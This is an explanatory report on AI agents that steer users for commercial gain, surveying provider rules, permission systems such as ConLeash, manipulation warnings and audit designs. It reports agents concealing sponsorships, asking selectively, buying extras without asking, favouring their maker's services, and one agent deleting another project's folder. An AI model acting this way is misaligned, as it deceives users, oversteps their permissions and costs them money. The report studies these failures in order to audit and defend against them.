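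OpenAI and Anthropic both have their models take instructions from businesses as well as users. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* tells Claude to give weight to instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. A travel company can therefore tell either company's model to offer its insurance. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses limit what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. It also forbids Claude to deceive users in harmful ways or create false urgency on a business's behalf, and says Claude shouldn't favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help.

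These protections would prevent a lie about the policy. They are less clear about a truthful sales pitch that doesn't mention the traveller's existing cover, or an instruction to buy the company's insurance for everyone. Agency law would require the traveller's informed consent to this divided loyalty. The developers' rules leave the model to judge whether the company has gone beyond what they allow.

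Both documents also leave it largely to the model to judge when to ask. OpenAI's update has a new section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This could spare users many questions, but an agent that infers more permission from old conversations will sometimes infer permission that nobody gave. Anthropic's constitution warns that stopping to ask can waste a user's time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. It says the best time to pause for confirmation is just before a potentially destructive action. Buying cheap insurance that the traveller can cancel would probably not count as destructive.

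In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. One difficult case is a small commission on a product that most customers want.

Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. *The Quiet Bundling*, an online essay, reports experiments in which coding agents could choose which company's AI service to build into a program. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost always. When told that the rival's service was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, because the models may be most familiar with their own maker's tools. But whatever the reason for the choice, a programmer who accepts it pays the model's maker.

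Users can't sue a provider merely because its model broke the Model Spec or the constitution. But if a company tells the public that its agent won't favour the company's interests, and then trains or instructs the agent to favour them, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have to show that the statement was a promise rather than an aspiration, and that it mattered to consumers. Some of the promises are also hard to check from outside. *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that OpenAI's public commitments extend to the intent behind training, which nobody can measure directly from a model's behaviour.

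## Designs and audits that reduce steering

Users can't easily check a company's promises about its agent, so another approach is to leave the agent fewer decisions. If a traveller requires the agent to ask before buying any extra, the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely the traveller is to object, so a commission can't distort that estimate.

### Boundaries built from earlier decisions

Many agents apply each permission to a whole tool, so a user who clicks "Always allow" for an email tool approves every later email, regardless of recipient or attachments. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and replaces these broad permissions with narrower ones. ConLeash describes each action by four features: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does (read, write, delete or run code).

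An action can go ahead without a question only if an earlier approval covers all four features:

source ⊑ approved source, destination ⊑ approved destination, sensitivity ⊑ approved sensitivity, effects ⊑ approved effects

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". Suppose a traveller lets the agent email files from a folder called "Lisbon" to the conference organiser, and makes this permission permanent. The agent can then send the organiser a second file from that folder without asking. It has to ask before it takes a file from another folder, writes to a hotel or deletes anything. ConLeash follows the most specific earlier decision that covers an action. If no decision covers the action, or the most specific ones conflict, ConLeash asks the user and offers narrower and wider versions of the permission.

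Users can also write absolute rules in ordinary language, such as "never send my passport to anyone". ConLeash blocks any action it recognises as breaking such a rule, even if the user has given a broader permission. It tracks sensitive data through several steps, so an agent can't get around the rule by compressing the passport scan before sending it.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary interface with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls went ahead because an earlier decision covered them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface. Lasting permissions usually increase risk, but each one in ConLeash had a limited scope. Participants also wrote 48 absolute rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

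Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, but one of its developers moderated each session by video, which may have encouraged polite answers. A new question protects people only if they read it, and just three participants said they read permission prompts carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people with standing rules approved 133 of the 199 requests they got for actions outside the assigned task.

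The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. This comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled the actions using its definition of a boundary, whereas auto mode checks mainly for danger. But the difference can matter. In one session, auto mode let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another, because it treated deleting a local file as routine.

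ConLeash doesn't affect choices inside a boundary. If a traveller has approved any Lisbon hotel under €150 a night, the agent can still pick the one that pays a commission.

### Predicting what the user would say

An agent could instead learn to predict the user's answers to permission requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 203 people in the United States. Participants decided whether an imagined assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their other answers and from those of people with similar preferences.

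The model predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly, but it wrongly predicted consent for 15.2% of refusals. People agreed to share in 69% of the test cases, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been slightly more accurate than the model was when it had no data on a person's earlier decisions (66.9%). With a person's answers to one to four earlier requests, the model's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

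Accuracy varied widely between users, from 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth to 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the researchers grouped users by accuracy, but users in the worst-predicted group also tended to be less consistent. One person shared data freely for travel and health but usually refused for shopping and finance, and the model predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time. An audit of such an assistant should therefore apply the earlier fairness measures to people with unusual preferences as well as to demographic groups.

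The test also left out many difficult cases. It used only the answers "always share" and "never share", although people asked to be consulted next time in more than half of their decisions. People's past answers can also be a poor guide to their interests. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data it requested, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to share the same unneeded data.

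The model was 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about. If it decided only those, then out of 1,000 requests it would decide 259, get about 15 wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would ask the user nothing and get about 149 wrong. A provider that profits from shared data has a reason to let the model decide more requests.

### Comparing the methods

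In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and tested them in three scenarios. They found that user input could make an agent much safer and that AI help could reduce the effort of deciding. No assistant was best in every scenario. The users were three kinds of simulated responder, so the results depend on how realistically they behaved, including how quickly they tired of questions.

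| Method | Accuracy | Burden on the user | Main failures | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConLeash | Right at 98.2% of steps in its own benchmark | No new question for 41.9% of tool calls | Vague rules and mislabelled actions | Yes, 16 people used it |
| Permission prediction | Right for 85.1% of answers, or 94.4% of the most confident quarter | No questions, or questions about 74% of requests | Predicts consent for 15.2% of refusals and fits inconsistent users badly | Partly: it predicted real people's answers, but nobody used it |
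| The six Janus assistants | No assistant was best in every scenario | AI help could reduce effort | A rule that suits one case may not suit the next | No, only simulated users |

The first two accuracy figures measure different things. ConLeash's score is how often it matched labels that the researchers derived by simulating ConLeash's own procedure on partly synthetic tasks. The prediction model had a harder test, because its score is how often it matched what people said they wanted.

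### Fixed rules or learned ones

A user can read a fixed rule and know roughly what it allows, but the rule may not suit a new situation. In the experiment on standing rules, "never spend money" would have blocked unrequested travel insurance, but also the airport ride the user had asked for. A traveller whose flight is cancelled at midnight might gladly pay €155 for a room despite having set a €150 limit. ConLeash also can't yet handle conditions such as "allow this for today".

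Users can also lose track of permissions. Two permissions can overlap in *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access. For example, a traveller might let an agent read October's calendar and later give it access to the whole year. If the traveller then removes the October permission, the agent can still read that month. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder permanently.

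Fixed rules often depend on a learned component too, because software has to recognise which actions a rule covers. A classifier built by the researcher who ran the standing-rules experiment sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of a "never" rule for each category, it missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. ConLeash applies its rules exactly but relies on a language model to describe each action, so if the model labels a passport scan as harmless, the right rule won't apply.

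Learned permissions can save users from writing rules, but they are harder to inspect. A traveller can see that a rule covers one folder and one recipient, but can't easily tell why a model predicts a "yes". Whether a prediction is acceptable depends partly on the possible loss. Suppose answering a question takes €2 worth of the user's attention, and predictions are wrong 5.6% of the time. Predicting the answer instead of asking then makes sense only when a mistake would cost less than about €36. That might cover sharing someone's taste in music but not their passport number.

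An agent can combine the two methods by applying fixed rules to passports, payments and paid extras, and using predictions for low-risk decisions within those limits. Users would still need to be able to see and reverse what the model decided for them. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that people should decide uncertain cases and be able to withdraw permissions.

### Tools that help the user resist

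The methods above limit what an agent may do, but users may also need help when a website or agent tries to influence their decisions.

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an assistant that answers routine consent requests, such as cookie banners, according to the user's privacy profile. It might accept analytics cookies on news sites for someone who worries little about privacy, but would reject third-party tracking for someone who cares a lot. It would pass unclear or high-risk requests to the user, explain what was uncertain, and suggest another service if even the minimum consent was too risky.

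Freiberger proposes this design but reports no test of it on people. Its main weakness is that the assistant has to detect its own uncertainty, so it would accept a harmful request if it confidently misread the privacy policy. Freiberger also warns that vendors' incentives could influence the assistant, and that its record of the user's habits would itself be sensitive. The design would keep that record on the user's device and let the user review past decisions.

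AI Watchdog, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, monitors a user's conversation with a chatbot and warns them about five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouritism towards a brand and changes that the user didn't ask for. A separate model checks each message, and an animated dog in the browser delivers the warnings. Because the tool doesn't depend on the chatbot, an outside group could run it.

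The researchers tested four versions on people, with a fifth group that received no help. Some participants learned about the tactics before the conversation, while others got warnings as the tactics appeared. Half of the versions also required a written response. Only immediate warnings without a written response had a statistically significant effect, reducing the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When immediate warnings required a written response, the share was 63.0%. That didn't differ reliably from either figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether requiring a response made the warnings less effective.

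The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Participants may have become more suspicious of the chatbot's advice in general. If so, warnings could also lead people to reject good recommendations, and frequent false alarms would make this worse.

AI Watchdog would probably miss less obvious kinds of steering. The selective questions in Li's test contain no flattery or brand names, and an agent that buys insurance without asking may produce no message to check.

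**Asking for a comparison table.** Users can also protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* tested this in the sponsored-flight experiment described earlier. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. The table presumably helps because it shows the price difference to both the model and the user. The experiment tested models rather than people, so it didn't measure what travellers would have booked.

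The method doesn't protect users when every option is bad. Without the table request, all twelve models usually promoted payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, to a user in financial trouble. The ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve this problem. A table of three payday lenders would help someone find the cheapest one, but it wouldn't help them realise that they should avoid all three.

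A table is also less useful if it omits good options. The flight test supplied both flights, but an agent that searches for itself could leave out the cheaper one.

### Auditing when an agent asks

An audit can detect steering that users can't see. Researchers have tried most parts of such an audit separately, but no published audit seems to have applied them all to a deployed agent.

1. **Record preferences first.** Before the agent starts, each participant states what they want, what they would refuse and how much each outcome matters to them. The auditor separately records what the assigned task authorises, because people can want something that they haven't authorised. The questions should be specific. In the standing-rules experiment, people judged two examples in each category of action, and their two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases.
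2. **Change only the incentive.** The auditor runs the same request with the same options, prices and user history, once with a commission and once without. As in the sponsored-flight experiment, the commission should go to a randomly chosen option.
3. **Change only the default or the time of asking.** One test might preselect the insurance or leave the box empty. Another might ask about it at the start or at checkout.
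4. **Record the questions that the agent didn't ask.** At each step, the auditor notes whether the agent should have acted, asked or refused, and compares this with what it did. ConLeash's benchmark labels every step in this way. A log that contains only the agent's questions can't reveal a missing one.
5. **Compare the results with the recorded preferences.** The auditor calculates how much each person lost, how many questions they answered and which unwanted actions they approved, and then compares groups of users.

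An auditor can use simulated users to test whether a commission changes the agent's behaviour. The auditor needs real people, randomly assigned to different versions, to test whether a default or a late question changes people's choices. Asking participants whether they felt in control isn't enough, because participants in the standing-rules experiment reported similarly high control with all three permission systems, even though one system let through more actions outside the task.

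Suppose an auditor runs 200 simulated trips with no commission on the insurance and 200 otherwise identical trips with a €25 commission.

| What the agent did about insurance | No commission | €25 commission |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the traveller | 180 | 110 |
| Bought it without asking | 10 | 80 |
| Left it out without asking | 10 | 10 |
| Bought it without asking for a traveller who didn't want it | 1 | 12 |

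The purchases in the last row are also counted in the second. The agent asked 90% of the time without the commission and 55% with it. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on this 35-point difference is about eight points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. At €40 for each unwanted policy, the silent purchases cost travellers €40 in total without the commission and €480 with it. All 400 trips may have ended with a valid booking, in which case an auditor who checked only whether the agent completed the task would have found no problem.

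Smaller effects require more runs. If the commission reduced the rate of asking from 90% to 85%, the auditor would need about 680 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent with many customers could still earn a lot from a change that small.

### Why the final answer isn't enough

Li's test with simulated shoppers showed that an auditor who reads only the agent's recommendation can miss selective questioning, because the recommendation may follow correctly from what the user said. Recording shoppers' preferences beforehand solves this problem. If a shopper recorded that sound quality mattered most, the auditor can see that the agent never asked about it and recommended the wrong headphones. The auditor can then replay the conversation, replacing the agent's question with a neutral one. If the recommendation changes, the original question affected the result.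 If the agent asks the original question more often when one product pays a commission, the commission is the likely reason.

### What an outside auditor needs

Michael and Roesner could watch commercial agents but not inspect their software. Outsiders also can't switch off a provider's commission. Comparing hotels that pay a commission with hotels that don't is a weaker test than switching it off, because the hotels may also differ in quality.

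To run the full audit, an outsider needs several kinds of access:

- test accounts in which the provider can switch commissions, defaults and the agent's memory on and off;
- the agent's hidden instructions, its rules for ranking options and its commission terms;
- independent logs of the options it found, the ones it rejected, and every approval that software gave in the user's place;
- a fixed version of the agent, with permission to run it many times and publish the results.

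The fixed version matters because a model can change while its name stays the same. *Just Ask for a Table* found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, whereas the original study's results implied about 71%. A model update is a likely reason, but the researchers couldn't rule out others. They also had no access to two newer OpenAI models from the original study.

Auditors should publish their own code and raw results as well, because small errors in an audit can hide large effects. The same researchers used a second model to judge the chatbots' answers and at first set its reply limit too low. It returned blank verdicts, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original results suggested about 65%. In another early version, the judge had access to the chatbots' private reasoning and counted a sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsoring"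 appeared there, although the user would never have seen it. This reduced the measured rate of concealment to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.
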